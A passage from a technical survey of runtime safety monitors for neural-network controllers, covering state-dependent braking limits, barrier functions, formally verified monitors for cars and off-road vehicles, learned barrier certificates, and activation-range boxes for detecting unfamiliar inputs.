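| The gap may be 0.5 m smaller than measured | 36.5 m |
| The readings are 0.05 s old, at steady speed | 37.5 m |
| The brakes deliver only 5 m/s² | 44.3 m |

The sensor errors and the delay together add 2.2 metres, while the weaker brakes add almost 7. The limit therefore depends mostly on the brakes and the road, which work on the network or the sensors will not improve.

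If the obstacle is another moving car, its stopping distance reduces the gap that the car behind needs. Prebet and colleagues assume that the car ahead may brake with the maximum force physically possible, while the following car can rely only on a guaranteed minimum. If both travel at 20 m/s and the car ahead can brake at up to 8 m/s², it needs at least 25 metres to stop, so the gap needed for a = 0 falls from 35.3 to 10.3 metres. If it can actually brake at 10 m/s², it may stop in 20 metres, and the supervisor's limit is 5 metres too short.

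### Why a fixed range is not enough

Both 0 and 2 m/s² are ordinary accelerations well inside the range of the car's actuators, so a fixed range check would accept them at a gap of 35 metres just as it does on an empty road. Narrowing the range doesn't solve the problem, because at 20 m/s and a gap of 33.3 metres, only full braking avoids the collision. A fixed range that is safe in every such state would contain only −6 m/s², and the car would never drive.

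Because of inertia, a command changes the car's speed gradually, and the speed changes the gap gradually, so a crash can become unavoidable well before anything looks wrong. At a gap of 10 metres and a speed of 20 m/s, no command can prevent the crash, but a check that the gap is positive would still pass. For systems with dynamics, the Bureau of Indian Standards edition of TR 5469 therefore calls for the monitor to detect a problem while the back-up controller can still reach a safe state without violating a constraint on the way.

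### Invariant sets and barrier functions

For the stationary obstacle, the invariant set consists of the states in which the car can still stop. Engineers can describe it with the function

h(g, v) = g − v²/(2b),

which is the gap left over after full braking. A state belongs to the set if h ≥ 0. To see that full braking keeps the car inside, compare one cycle at 20 m/s. The gap shrinks by 1.97 metres, and the braking distance also shrinks by 1.97 metres, from 33.33 to 31.36. The function h stays the same, and the car comes to rest with that much room to spare.

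The supervisor predicts the state x⁺ that the proposed command would produce at the end of the cycle and accepts the command if h(x⁺) ≥ 0. Substituting the new gap, g − vT − aT²/2, and the new speed, v + aT, into this condition gives the braking inequality above. The car is also safe between checks, because the gap only shrinks as the car moves forward and is still nonnegative at the end of the cycle.

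A function used in this way is a barrier function. A common form of the test also limits how fast the system may approach the boundary:

h(x⁺) ≥ (1 − γ) · h(x), with 0 < γ ≤ 1.

With γ = 1, this is the basic test h(x⁺) ≥ 0. Smaller values make the supervisor react earlier and more gently, but they also enlarge the region in which the network cannot choose freely. At 20 m/s and a gap of 40 metres, h is 6.67 metres. Holding the speed for one cycle lowers it to 4.67, which passes the basic test. With γ = 0.1, h may not fall below 6.0, so the supervisor requires braking of about 4 m/s², although holding the speed would still leave the car 4.67 metres from the point where it has to brake.

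### ModelPlex: from a proof to a run-time test

The braking formula is simple to derive by hand, but it is easy to miss a case, such as a car that stops in the middle of a cycle. The theorem prover KeYmaera X lets engineers check the derivation by machine. It uses differential dynamic logic, a logic for programs that mix discrete commands with continuous motion. A companion method, ModelPlex, then turns the proved model into a run-time test.

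Prebet and colleagues explain the method with a simple car whose controller can set the velocity v directly. The car's position p must stay positive. The engineers describe the plant by the differential equation p′ = v and add a clock t that makes the controller run again within T seconds. Next they write a control envelope, a program that permits every safe command instead of choosing one. Here it permits any v with p + Tv > 0. They prove in KeYmaera X that p > 0 holds after any number of cycles, using p > 0 as the invariant.

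ModelPlex then derives a formula that compares the values before a control decision with those after it, which carry a plus sign. The formula is true if the envelope could have made the same change:

p⁺ = p and p + Tv⁺ > 0 and t⁺ = 0.

The middle part limits the command. At p = 1 metre and T = 0.1 seconds, it accepts any velocity above −10 m/s. The other parts check that the control software has not changed the stored position and has restarted the clock. The result contains only arithmetic and comparisons, so the supervisor can evaluate it quickly and without any information about the network.

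The guarantee applies only while the plant behaves as the differential equation describes. ModelPlex can therefore also produce a monitor that tests whether the plant's observed motion is one the model allows.

The formula can also be used before operation. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer try to prove that a given network satisfies it for every state in the invariant set. Their example is a cruise control whose envelope always permits full braking and permits other accelerations under extra conditions. The proof can ignore states outside the invariant set because a car that obeys the formula never reaches them. If the proof succeeds, the network can run without the monitor.

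### The neural car-control study

Prebet and colleagues applied ModelPlex to a shared verification challenge on highway driving. The network scores three actions, "brake", "idle" and "accelerate", and the surrounding software carries out the one with the highest score. The proof covers a single lane and allows the reaction time and braking force to vary within bounds. It shows that two cars in the model never collide, however long the trip, if the following car starts with enough room to stop at its guaranteed braking force.

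The monitor always accepts "brake". It accepts "idle" or "accelerate" only if the car could carry out that action for T seconds and still stop behind the car ahead. Prebet and colleagues tested two ways of enforcing this. One overwrites an unsafe action with a fallback action, and the other, called justified speculative control, picks the action the network rates highest among those the monitor accepts.

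They then simulated 1,000 trips in which the car ahead made an emergency stop and the following car had only its guaranteed minimum braking force. Every trip began inside the invariant set, so the following car could always have stopped in time. The network crashed in 99.6% of trips without a monitor and in none with either form of enforcement. The unmonitored network had been trained mostly behind cars that braked gently, and with stronger brakes than the specification guarantees.

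Good test results cannot replace the monitor. Prebet and colleagues trained a second network with frequent emergency stops, and it completed 1,000 test trips without a crash. A systematic search for violations of the formula still found 11,059 unsafe regions of the network's input space. Simulations that started from these regions produced 4,852 crashes when the car ahead drove normally and 8,713 when it braked hard. In a small share of these cases, the simulated car crashed even if it braked at once, which the proof rules out. These crashes occurred because the simulator calculated the motion in steps that were too coarse, and they disappeared with finer steps.

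The study also found that "brake" could make the car accelerate in the simulator's default configuration. The action lowered a reference speed by one step, and a low-level controller then moved the car towards that speed. If the car was driving at 10 m/s and the reference speed was 20 m/s, "brake" lowered the reference to 15 m/s and the car accelerated. A monitor that always accepts "brake" would have approved this, so the fault matters to anyone who checks a signal between two parts of a controller. Prebet and colleagues switched to a configuration in which the actions set the acceleration directly.

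The simulator also differed from the model in other ways. It occasionally produced speeds outside the permitted range, so the researchers had to widen the bounds of one check. They also had to relax the plant monitor, because the strict version would have detected a mismatch in most states and switched off justified speculative control there. The absence of crashes is strong evidence for the limit on the action, but the simulator did not fully satisfy the assumptions of the proof.

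### The waypoint study

The gap between model and reality was wider in *Formally Verified Safety Net for Waypoint Navigation Neural Network Controllers*, by Kopylov, Mitsch and colleagues. The paper concerns a US Army autonomous off-road vehicle. A planner gives the vehicle waypoints, each with a position, a heading, a maximum speed and an error margin, and a neural network steers towards them. A waypoint is an intermediate output, and it can be impossible to reach, for instance if it requires a turn tighter than the vehicle can make.

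Kopylov and colleagues simplify the geometry by describing the vehicle with two turning points, the centres of the tightest circles it can drive to the left and to the right. A vehicle can switch directly from its tightest left turn to its tightest right turn only where the two circles touch, so their centres must be two turning radii apart, or 10 metres for a turning radius of 5 metres. Such minimum distances between the vehicle's turning points and those of the waypoint define much of the safe region.

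They proved two theorems in KeYmaera X. The first is that a vehicle in the safe region that takes a safe action for a given time is still in the region afterwards. The second is that every state in the region either counts as having reached the waypoint or has at least one safe steering command. Together the theorems support two checks. Before driving, the system can test whether the planner's waypoint is feasible from the current state. While driving, the monitor can test whether the network's steering and acceleration are safe actions.

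The second theorem shows only that the command is safe for some positive length of time, which may be very short. This fits Kopylov and colleagues' assumption that the controller can act at any moment, but it does not establish that a safe command exists for a full control cycle of fixed length. The model also assumes flat ground and steering that responds instantly.

In a simple simulation, the network reached more than 99% of randomly chosen feasible waypoints, and the monitor worked there too. On the vehicle, the first definition of feasibility was so strict that it classed too many of the planner's waypoints as unsafe, so Kopylov and colleagues relaxed the definition, proved it again and retrained the network. The real vehicle also responded more slowly and less accurately than the simulated one, so they trained a new network on a more realistic model. Its testers reported that it drove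 well, but the monitor still relied on the old, simple model and did not apply to the real vehicle. Updating the monitor required a new proof rather than just retraining, and the existing proof had taken several person-months.

### Do limits cancel the benefit of learning?

TR 5469 objects that simple limits make the learned part imitate the limiter. This objection applies in full to the fixed range for the car, which allows only full braking, so the car brakes fully whatever the network outputs.

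According to TR 5469, limits should restrict safe behaviour as little as possible and, for a plant with dynamics, depend on its state. In the braking example, if the network never outputs an acceleration above 2 m/s², the state-dependent limit does not affect it until the gap falls to 36.0 metres. The limit then tightens until only full braking remains, at 33.3 metres. At 20 m/s, the car covers those 2.7 metres in less than 0.14 seconds. The network does imitate the limiter at the end, but only where every safe controller would have to.

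This calculation assumes a known braking force. If the supervisor has to allow for a wet road with b = 3 m/s², the required gap for a = 0 is 68.7 metres. On a dry road, this rules out more than 33 metres in which the network could have driven safely. The objection can therefore still apply when the plant is uncertain, even if the formula is exact. TR 5469 notes that invariant sets are typically conservative, because they do not actively steer the system back towards safer regions.

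The two studies give some support to each side. In the car simulations with emergency stops, monitoring raised the average reward, the simulator's measure of good driving, from 5.44 to 16.47, so the limits did not make the controller worse at its task. But the enforcement method did affect its behaviour, as the car idled in 6.3% of time steps with justified speculative control and never idled with overwriting. In the waypoint study, the first limits were too restrictive. Kopylov and colleagues suspect that even the relaxed region is smaller than necessary, and their trained networks tended to be less conservative about safety than the formal model, but they had not proved that the larger region is safe. The reply to the objection is therefore sound in principle, but someone must find and justify a less restrictive limit before it can help.

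### Testing a barrier that was itself learned

Nobody can write down a function as simple as g − v²/(2b) for a robot arm controlled from camera images. Developers can instead train a barrier function from data, but the limit may be wrong for the same reasons as the network it supervises. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a statistical test that checks for such errors during operation.

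Their barrier B measures danger, so high values are bad, unlike those of h. It has to satisfy three conditions. B is never negative, it is at least 1 outside the safe set, and its expected value after the next step is no higher than its present value:

E[B(x⁺) | x] ≤ B(x).

If all three conditions hold, the probability of ever leaving the safe set is at most the value of B at the start, so a start with B = 0.02 carries a risk of at most 2%. Developers can build the first two conditions into the function. The third depends on the plant's actual behavior and can fail if the plant differs from the training data.

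Random disturbances will sometimes raise B even when the condition holds, so the monitor accumulates evidence over many steps. It starts with M = 1 and after each step multiplies M by 1 + λδ, where δ is the change in B and λ is a weight set before the step. If the condition holds, M does not grow on average, whatever rule sets the weights. By Ville's inequality, the probability that M ever reaches 1/α is then at most α. With α = 5%, the monitor raises an alarm at M = 20, and a run with a valid barrier has at most a 5% chance of triggering it.

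λ determines how quickly the monitor detects an invalid barrier. With λ = 1/B, M is the current value of B divided by its starting value. If B falls from 0.1 to 0.02 and then climbs to 0.4, M ends at only 4. Cao and colleagues set λ to zero while B has recently been falling, so that the fall does not offset evidence from a later climb. In the ideal case, M stays at 1 during the fall and reaches 0.4/0.02 = 20 during the climb, which is enough to raise an alarm.

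The evaluation used 1,000 simulated runs from each of 1,000 starting states. On two systems with valid barriers, no starting state had an alarm rate above 0.9%, well below the guaranteed limit of 5%. On two systems with invalid barriers, the alarm rate exceeded 5% for 82.1% and 79.0% of starting states. With the simpler choice λ = 1/B, it exceeded 5% for only 18.1% and 24.0% of them.

An alarm in this test means that the barrier is no longer justified, not necessarily that an accident is near. In one of the systems with an invalid barrier, a stricter early threshold still produced alarms in 47% of runs, although no run left the safe set. These alarms correctly indicated a problem with the barrier, but a supervisor's false alarm is usually defined as a failed check when the system would have stayed safe. By that definition they were all false alarms, and the 5% guarantee doesn't cover them.

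Cao and colleagues injected six faults, such as rotating the motion commands by 180°, into a pre-trained policy that turns images and instructions into robot arm movements. The arm left its permitted workspace in 46.11% of 180 faulty runs. Stopping the arm when the alarm went off reduced this to 10.56%. In one run the alarm came at step 154, and without the stop the arm left the workspace at step 206. In some other runs the arm left within 35 to 39 steps, before enough evidence had accumulated to trigger the alarm.

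The 10.56% result used a threshold that starts low and rises during the run. This gives up the standard guarantee, because the bound on the probability of an alarm when the barrier is valid rises from α = 10% to about 27%. No run without a fault raised an alarm. With a constant threshold, which keeps the guarantee, 22.22% of the faulty runs still left the workspace. For a hazard that develops within a few dozen steps, a direct limit on the hand's position and speed would be a sensible addition, because it can trigger without first accumulating evidence.

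### Written rules as a source of limits

Some hazards already have limits written in words. Laboratory manuals, for instance, forbid certain mixtures and set maximum temperatures. *LabGuard* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) translates such rules into checks on a laboratory robot's proposed actions. A language model converts each rule into a fixed set of fields: the type of constraint, the substances, the actions it applies to, the condition to test, the severity and the response. A conventional compiler then builds the check from these fields.

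One example is a rule for hydrochloric acid that forbids mixing it with sodium hypochlorite, the active ingredient of bleach. When the robot proposes to pour, transfer or mix, the guard derived from this rule tests whether the destination container already holds an incompatible substance, and blocks the action if it does. This is an expected-value check because the only acceptable result is "no". It depends on a correct record of what each container holds, which is easy to keep in a simulator but harder in a real laboratory. Yang and colleagues tested the system only in simulation.

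The translation is the weak point. The language model reproduced the exact condition in only 23.1% of cases on rules from sources it had not seen in training, although it was much better at identifying the actions a rule applies to. In a replay of 70 unsafe scenarios, the guards caught 41. Guards based on correct translations written by people caught 54, so 13 of the misses were due to the translation. The other 16 involved hazards that the system had no suitable type of check for, such as a reaction that heats up by itself.

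Yang and colleagues report that unsafe events fell from 39.5% to 23.8%, but both figures come from runs with guards, and the higher one is for a language model without special training for the task. In a separate pouring test designed to provoke unsafe behaviour, a robot without guards committed 2.8 violations per run, compared with 0.6 for the full system. On their own, conventional limits on the arm's workspace, joints and speed achieved most of this improvement, reducing violations to 0.9 per run.

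## Ranges for hidden activations taken from training data

Engineers take limits on hidden activations from data because they cannot derive them from the need to avoid a collision, as they can a limit on a car's acceleration. They run the training data through the trained network, record the activations of a chosen layer and store the region they occupy. In operation, the supervisor flags any input whose activations fall outside that region.

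Most research on this method uses image classifiers, networks that assign each image to one of several classes, such as the digits 0 to 9. Researchers usually test whether the monitor detects images from a class that the network was not trained on.

### Boxes around the training data

Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, describe the region with boxes. They build the monitor in four steps:

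1. Group the training inputs by class, keep those that the network classifies correctly, and record their activation vectors at the chosen layer.
2. Divide the vectors of each class into clusters of similar vectors.
3. For each cluster, store the lowest and highest value of every neuron. These limits form the smallest box around the cluster.
4. If necessary, enlarge the boxes by a margin.

At run time, the network predicts a class, and the supervisor accepts the prediction if the activation vector lies in at least one of the boxes for that class. A vector that lies only in a box for another class fails the check.

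Wu, Falcone and Bensalem (2021), in *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes*, give an example with five vectors from a layer of two neurons:

| Vector | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First neuron | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Second neuron | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

A single box around all five runs from 0.1 to 1.0 for the first neuron and from 0.2 to 1.0 for the second. Most of it is empty. The first three vectors form one cluster and the last two another, and the boxes around these clusters are [0.1, 0.2] × [0.5, 1.0] and [0.6, 1.0] × [0.2, 0.3]. Together they cover an eighth of the area of the single box. Three new vectors show the effect:

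| New vector | Single box | Two boxes | Two boxes, each 10% wider |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.15, 0.7) | accept | accept | accept |
| (0.204, 0.8) | accept | reject | accept |
| (0.6, 0.6) | accept | reject | reject |

Only clustering detects that the vector (0.6, 0.6) is far from all five training vectors. The margin prevents a false alarm on (0.204, 0.8), which is almost the same as a training vector.

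### Choosing the clusters, the margin and the layer

Henzinger and colleagues form the clusters with k-means, which divides vectors into k groups so that the squared distances to the group averages are small. They increase k until one more cluster would reduce the sum of these squared distances by less than a chosen share τ. For the five vectors, the second cluster reduces the sum by 80% and the third by 50%, so with τ = 0.6 the process stops at two clusters.

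Henzinger and colleagues used τ = 0.07 for three of their four data sets. With that value, each of the five vectors would get its own box of zero size, and the monitor would reject almost every new vector. This is less of a problem for those three data sets, which had thousands of training images per class. The fourth, German traffic signs, had fewer than 1,000 images per class, so they raised τ to 0.3 and enlarged the boxes by 10%.

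If a ReLU neuron is zero for every vector in a cluster, its range is [0, 0], and a percentage margin doesn't widen it. Any positive activation, however small, then triggers an alarm. A fixed margin, such as 0.01 on each side, avoids this.

To measure how coarse the boxes are, Wu and colleagues divide the single box into equal cells and count the cells that the smaller boxes touch. In the example, the two boxes touch 7 of 25 cells, or 28%. They also build separate boxes from training inputs that the network misclassified. If a new vector lies in both a box for correct decisions and a box for misclassifications, the verdict is "uncertain". Frequent "uncertain" verdicts mean either that the boxes are too large or that the layer does not separate right decisions from wrong ones.

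The experiment covered 480 monitors, one for each combination of ten digits, four layers and twelve values of τ. The network correctly classified 99.24% of the test digits in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The test mixed 10,000 of these digits with 10,000 pictures of clothing. The monitors raised few false alarms, but they accepted many pictures of clothing because the boxes were too coarse. Smaller clusters improved detection, and in most cases the number of correctly accepted digits changed only when τ fell below 0.1. For four of the digits, however, τ made no difference at the reported layer.

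Henzinger and colleagues monitor layers near the output because they expect inputs of the same class to produce similar activations there. On MNIST, monitoring three layers instead of one produced more warnings, most of them correct. The extra layers helped mainly when the network had learned only a few of the ten digits. When it had learned most of them, the last hidden layer alone was precise enough.

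Henzinger and colleagues present their detection and false-alarm rates as charts. In an experiment with five known and five unknown digits, enlarging the boxes by 9% removed all false alarms. In another, they built the boxes from the test images of the known classes as well as the training images, which again removed the false alarms, often with little effect on detection. The second result is partly true by construction, because a box monitor accepts every correctly classified input used to build its boxes. It indicates what the monitor could do with enough data rather than how it performs on new data.

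The method checked 10,000 MNIST images in 2.1 seconds on a laptop, or about 0.2 milliseconds per image. More exact shapes take much longer. Octagons, which add diagonal limits for each pair of neurons, took 121 seconds, compared with 2 seconds for boxes. Boxes on four layers also detected more and raised fewer false alarms than octagons on one layer.

### On/off patterns instead of ranges

An older method, described in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018), records only whether each ReLU neuron's activation is above zero. The activations (0.2, 0, 1.7, 0, 0.4) become the pattern 10101. The supervisor accepts a new pattern if it differs in at most γ positions from a pattern that the network produced for a correctly classified training image of the same class. The number of differing positions is called the Hamming distance. With γ = 1, the pattern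 10100 is close enough to 10101 to pass, but 01100 is not.

Rescaling a neuron's weights makes a stored range useless but leaves the on/off pattern unchanged. However, the monitor ignores the size of activations. Activations of 0.4 and 400 give the same pattern, so the monitor may miss a hardware fault that turns one into the other.

With 40 neurons, each stored pattern has 40 neighbours at distance 1 and 780 at distance 2. To avoid listing them all, Cheng and colleagues use a binary decision diagram, a graph that checks one neuron at a time and merges branches that continue identically. A lookup checks each neuron at most once. Building the diagram is harder, and Cheng and colleagues put the practical limit at around 200 neurons. For larger layers, they monitor only the neurons that most influence the decision. When Henzinger and colleagues compared the methods on MNIST, the diagram took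 17 seconds to process the test images, compared with 2 seconds for the boxes. With 84 neurons, building the diagram ran out of memory on an 8-gigabyte machine.

*Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023), an overview of the field, describes later monitors that store the patterns as plain binary words instead of using the diagram, and count the differing bits directly. It also points out that the Hamming distance no longer measures similarity when several bits record each neuron's approximate value. For example, if 00, 01, 10 and 11 stand for four successive intervals, the neighbours 01 and 10 differ in two bits, while 00 and 10 differ in only one although they are further apart.

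Cheng and colleagues tested whether the monitor flags images that the network misclassifies. Their MNIST network misclassified 1.19% of the validation images. The last two columns of the table follow from this rate and their figures.

| Allowed differences γ | Images flagged | Flagged images that were errors | Errors caught | Correctly classified images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% | 69% | 6.9% |
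| 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% | 37% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 0.6% | 31.66% | 16% | 0.4% |

Cheng and colleagues emphasise that at γ = 2 the monitor is mostly silent and almost a third of its warnings are right, but it misses about five out of six errors. In a second network, they monitored 21 neurons and only the stop sign. Raising γ from 0 to 3 reduced the share of images flagged from 32.92% to 4.58%, and 54.54% of the remaining warnings were right. Both tests used familiar kinds of images, so they measure how well the monitor finds mistakes, not how well it recognises new kinds of images.

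### Why many limits multiply false alarms

Each neuron added to a box is another chance of a false alarm. Suppose each of n neurons leaves its range on a share p of safe inputs, independently of the others. The monitor then flags a share

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

of safe inputs. With 1,000 neurons that are each out of range once in 10,000 inputs, this is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. To keep the total at 0.1%, each neuron may leave its range only about once in a million inputs.

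Neurons in one layer receive the same inputs, so they are not independent. The monitor would flag 0.01% of safe inputs if all 1,000 neurons always left their ranges together, and 10% if no two ever did. The true rate lies between these, and developers have to measure it on data that they did not use to build the boxes.

More training data makes the ranges more reliable, but slowly. Suppose N training values and one new value come from the same source and are all different. Each of the N + 1 values is equally likely to be the highest, so the new one exceeds the upper limit with probability 1/(N + 1). The same holds for the lower limit, so the new value leaves the range with probability

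2/(N + 1).

A rate of one in 10,000 therefore requires about 20,000 training inputs, and one in a million requires about two million. Clustering makes such low rates harder to reach because each box is built only from the vectors in its own cluster. With 500 vectors in a cluster, a new vector that belongs there has about a 0.4% chance of falling outside the range at any given neuron. Smaller boxes detect more partly because they are built from less data, which also makes them raise more false alarms.

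One remedy is to tolerate a few violations. In the example with 1,000 independent neurons, allowing one neuron to be out of range reduces the false alarm rate from 9.5% to about 0.5%.

### Counting violations: the 2026 evaluation

Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026) turn this remedy into a score in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*. They count how many values lie outside each box of the predicted class and take the lowest count. Developers choose the count at which the monitor raises an alarm. A variant adds up how far the values fall outside their limits, so one extreme value can also produce a high score.

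They also extend the boxes to convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image. For each filter, they record only the lowest response, the highest response and the share of positions with a positive response. Storing a range for every position would make the monitor react whenever an object moves sideways.

Yahiaoui and colleagues evaluated the method on collections of photographs with 10 to 1,000 classes. The table gives the false-alarm rate when the threshold is low enough to detect 95% of unfamiliar images. These rates are for the version that weights each class's count by the probability the network assigns to that class.

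| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images very different | Unfamiliar images similar |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 20.1% | 34.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 42.2% | 58.2% |
| ImageNet-200 | 22.5% | 58.4% |
| ImageNet-1K | 22.4% | 66.2% |

These rates are competitive. On the very different images, the method or its distance-based variant did best for the first three collections, and no rival method did well on every collection. But even the lowest false-alarm rate would be far too high for a controller, because a vehicle that processes ten images a second would get two false alarms a second. A higher threshold reduces false alarms, but the monitor then detects fewer of the unfamiliar images.

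Yahiaoui and colleagues also varied which layers they used. They measured the effect with the AUROC, the probability that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher score than a random familiar one. On CIFAR-100, adding convolutional layers to the last hidden layer raised the AUROC from 83.5% to about 90% for unfamiliar images very different from the familiar ones, but lowered it from 79.6% to 76.2% for similar ones. Early layers respond to edges and textures, which help to tell a photograph from a handwritten digit but not one kind of animal from another. The best choice of layers therefore depends on which kind of unfamiliar input developers want to detect.

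More clusters improved detection on CIFAR-10 but slightly worsened it for similar images on CIFAR-100, which has fewer images per class. This fits the calculation above. Computing the scores added little run time, taking 0.8 seconds for the CIFAR-100 test compared with 4 seconds for running the network.

The experiments cover only classification. For networks that output a number, such as a steering angle, Yahiaoui and colleagues suggest treating the training data as one set instead of dividing it by class.

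### Empty corners inside a box

Boxes that are too small cause false alarms, but a box can also be too large in places without anyone noticing. The single box around the five vectors has training vectors near two of its corners and none near the other two, at (0.1, 0.2) and (1.0, 1.0). The monitor accepts a vector in either empty corner, even though it combines values that each occurred in training but never together.

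Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2022) study this weakness in *Prioritizing Corners in OoD Detectors via Symbolic String Manipulation*. A box for n neurons has 2ⁿ corners, or about 1.1 trillion for 40 neurons. The 60,000 training images of MNIST can occupy at most 60,000 of them, so almost all are empty. The researchers used a binary decision diagram to find empty corners that were also far from all training data. They drew ten artificial vectors from each of 1,000 such corners and fed them to the rest of the network, which classified many with high confidence.

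To fix this, they retrained only the layers behind the monitored one, so that the network assigns each of the ten digits a probability of about 0.1 in these corners. The monitored activations do not change, so the boxes remain valid. Accuracy on the test images stayed at 98.8%. Equal probabilities amount to "unknown", but a steering angle has no such neutral value, so a controller would need a separate output for "unknown".

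It is uncertain how often real inputs reach such corners. Cheng, Wu and colleagues altered images until their activations fell into a chosen corner, and in one case the network then misclassified a 1 as a 4. When they defined the corners more narrowly, such images were hard to find, though they could not rule out that some exist.

### Tests on vehicles, aircraft and robots

Cheng (2020), in *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns*, monitored a network that produces waypoints from camera images on a laboratory race track. The best ordinary monitor raised false alarms on 0.62% of images, partly because of tiny changes in daylight.

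To reduce them, Cheng widened the limits before operation. He assumed that each input value may vary by up to Δ and used interval arithmetic to calculate how far each monitored activation could move. For a neuron with weights 0.5 and −1 and Δ = 0.1, the sum can change by at most 0.5 · 0.1 + 1 · 0.1 = 0.15 in either direction. If the training data gave a sum of 0.3, the stored range must include 0.15 to 0.45. The resulting monitor provably never flags an input that differs from a training input by at most Δ in each value.

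This reduced the false-alarm rate to 0.125%. If the camera takes ten images a second, that means 45 false alarms an hour instead of 223. Cheng reports that the monitor still detected darkness, a construction site and ice on the track at roughly the same rate as before, but does not give that rate. He also found monitors that raised no false alarms but hardly ever warned of anything, so a monitor can't be judged by its false-alarm rate alone.

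*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) studies an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. A network estimates the aircraft's distance from the line and its heading, and a conventional controller steers. Instead of boxes, the run-time guard uses rules extracted from the network. It accepted 9,125 of 11,108 images (82.1%). When the guard rejects an image, the system takes another, and after a set number of rejections in a row the system stops or goes to a fail-safe state.

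If failures were independent, three in a row would occur about 0.6% of the time, but successive images of the same stretch of taxiway may well fail for the same reason. Păsăreanu and colleagues also assume that the images in operation come from the same distribution as the test images. Their analysis therefore concerns the network's reliability in familiar conditions and does not measure how well the guard works in new ones.

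For robots, some researchers have replaced fixed limits with learned scores. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) applies learned detectors to the hidden vectors that represent a robot's actions. One model is trained on vectors from successful runs and another on vectors from failed runs, and the difference between their outputs indicates which kind of run the current vector resembles. In one version, each model learns to imitate a fixed random network on its own kind of run, and does so poorly on unfamiliar vectors. Such a detector can learn regions that separate limits on each value cannot match, but it needs examples of failure and cannot be reviewed as a list of limits.

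### What an accepted vector means

When a vector lies in a box, each monitored activation is within a range that occurred in training, but the output can still be wrong. Suppose a steering network has learned to follow lane markings and ignore everything else. A lorry parked beside visible markings may barely change the activations in the monitored layer, so the vector stays in its box while the car drives towards the lorry. The monitor cannot recover information that the network has discarded. It also does not check later layers, where errors can still arise.

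Defenders of the method reply that if a pattern or vector falls outside the stored region, it is certain that no training input used to build the region produced it. Cheng and colleagues argued in 2018 that this certainty makes certification easier than a statistical claim would, since real traffic will almost certainly differ from the test data. Henzinger and colleagues add that even a false alarm reveals a gap in the data used to build the boxes. Once no new input of a known class makes the boxes grow, every warning is genuine.

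A vector outside the boxes differs from every activation vector recorded in training, but it may be harmless, and a supervisor has to react to danger. Developers also cannot confirm that the boxes have stopped growing, since the next input may always extend one. The guarantee of dissimilarity is still useful where a controller has no physically meaningful signal to check, and developers can use the frequency of warnings to decide when a network needs new training data. A box can also be used to confirm that an output is safe if someone proves that the remaining layers give a safe output for every vector inside it.

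## Proofs that hold only while an intermediate value stays in range

Even if the whole network is too large for a proof, developers may be able to prove offline that its last few layers turn every vector in a box into a safe output. In this method, known as assume-guarantee reasoning, the developers assume that the activations entering those layers lie in the box, and the supervisor checks that assumption at run time.

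### The argument and its premises

Let h be the activation vector of a late layer, B the set it should lie in, g the function that the remaining layers compute, and Y the set of safe outputs. The conclusion that the present output is safe depends on four premises:

| Premise | What supports it |
|---|---|
| The present h lies in B. | The supervisor's check in every cycle |
| g turns every vector in B into an output in Y. | A proof before operation |
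| The device computes g as the proof describes it, from the same h that the supervisor checked. | Analysis and tests of the deployed program |
| Every output in Y is safe in the present situation. | Analysis of the plant and its hazards |

The run-time check verifies only the first premise. None of the premises refers to the input or the earlier layers, so the proof requires no analysis of either.

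A supervisor could also compare the output with Y directly. If Y is a fixed range, that check is simpler and protects the plant just as well. The proof lets developers know before release that the output cannot leave Y as long as the activations stay in B. Without it, they have to run the system to learn how often the output check interrupts the network.

### A worked example

Suppose the last layer computes a steering value from two activations,

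y = 0.5h₁ − 0.4h₂ + 0.1,

and that y is safe between −1 and 1. In the training data, h₁ lies in [0, 2] and h₂ in [0, 3]. Interval arithmetic replaces each activation with its range. The term 0.5h₁ lies in [0, 1] and −0.4h₂ in [−1.2, 0], so y lies in [−1.1, 1.1]. The proof fails by a small amount at both ends.

The arithmetic is exact here, because the vector (2, 0) really gives 1.1 and (0, 3) really gives −1.1. The trouble is that both vectors may be empty corners of the box. If the two activations rise and fall together in the training data, the developers can record that h₁ − h₂ always lies in [−1, 1] and have the supervisor check this too. The permitted vectors then form a polygon with five corners:

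| Corner (h₁, h₂) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (2, 1) | (2, 3) | (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output y | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | −0.1 | −0.3 |

A weighted sum takes its extreme values at corners, so y lies in [−0.3, 0.7], and the proof succeeds.

Now suppose h₁ = 4 at run time, so the guarantee no longer holds. With h₂ = 3 the output is 0.9, which is safe, and with h₂ = 1 it is 1.7, which is unsafe. The supervisor rejects both vectors because the proof covers neither. The first rejection is a false alarm, since that output is safe.

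If the remaining layers contain ReLU neurons, the ranges also determine how hard the proof is. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) explains that a ReLU neuron with a positive lower bound always passes its input on unchanged, and one with an upper bound of zero or less always outputs zero. Otherwise the neuron is "unstable", and an exact proof may have to cover both cases. Twenty unstable neurons can lead to about a million combinations. For a neuron with the sum h₁ − h₂ + 2, the box gives the range [−1, 4], so the neuron is unstable. The extra check on h₁ − h₂ narrows the range to [1, 3], so the proof only has to cover the case where the neuron passes its input on.

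### A network that outputs waypoints

In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019) applied this argument to a network developed by Audi. The network reads camera images and outputs the vehicle's next waypoint and orientation. They wanted to prove, for instance, that the network never suggests steering far to the left when the road bends strongly to the right.

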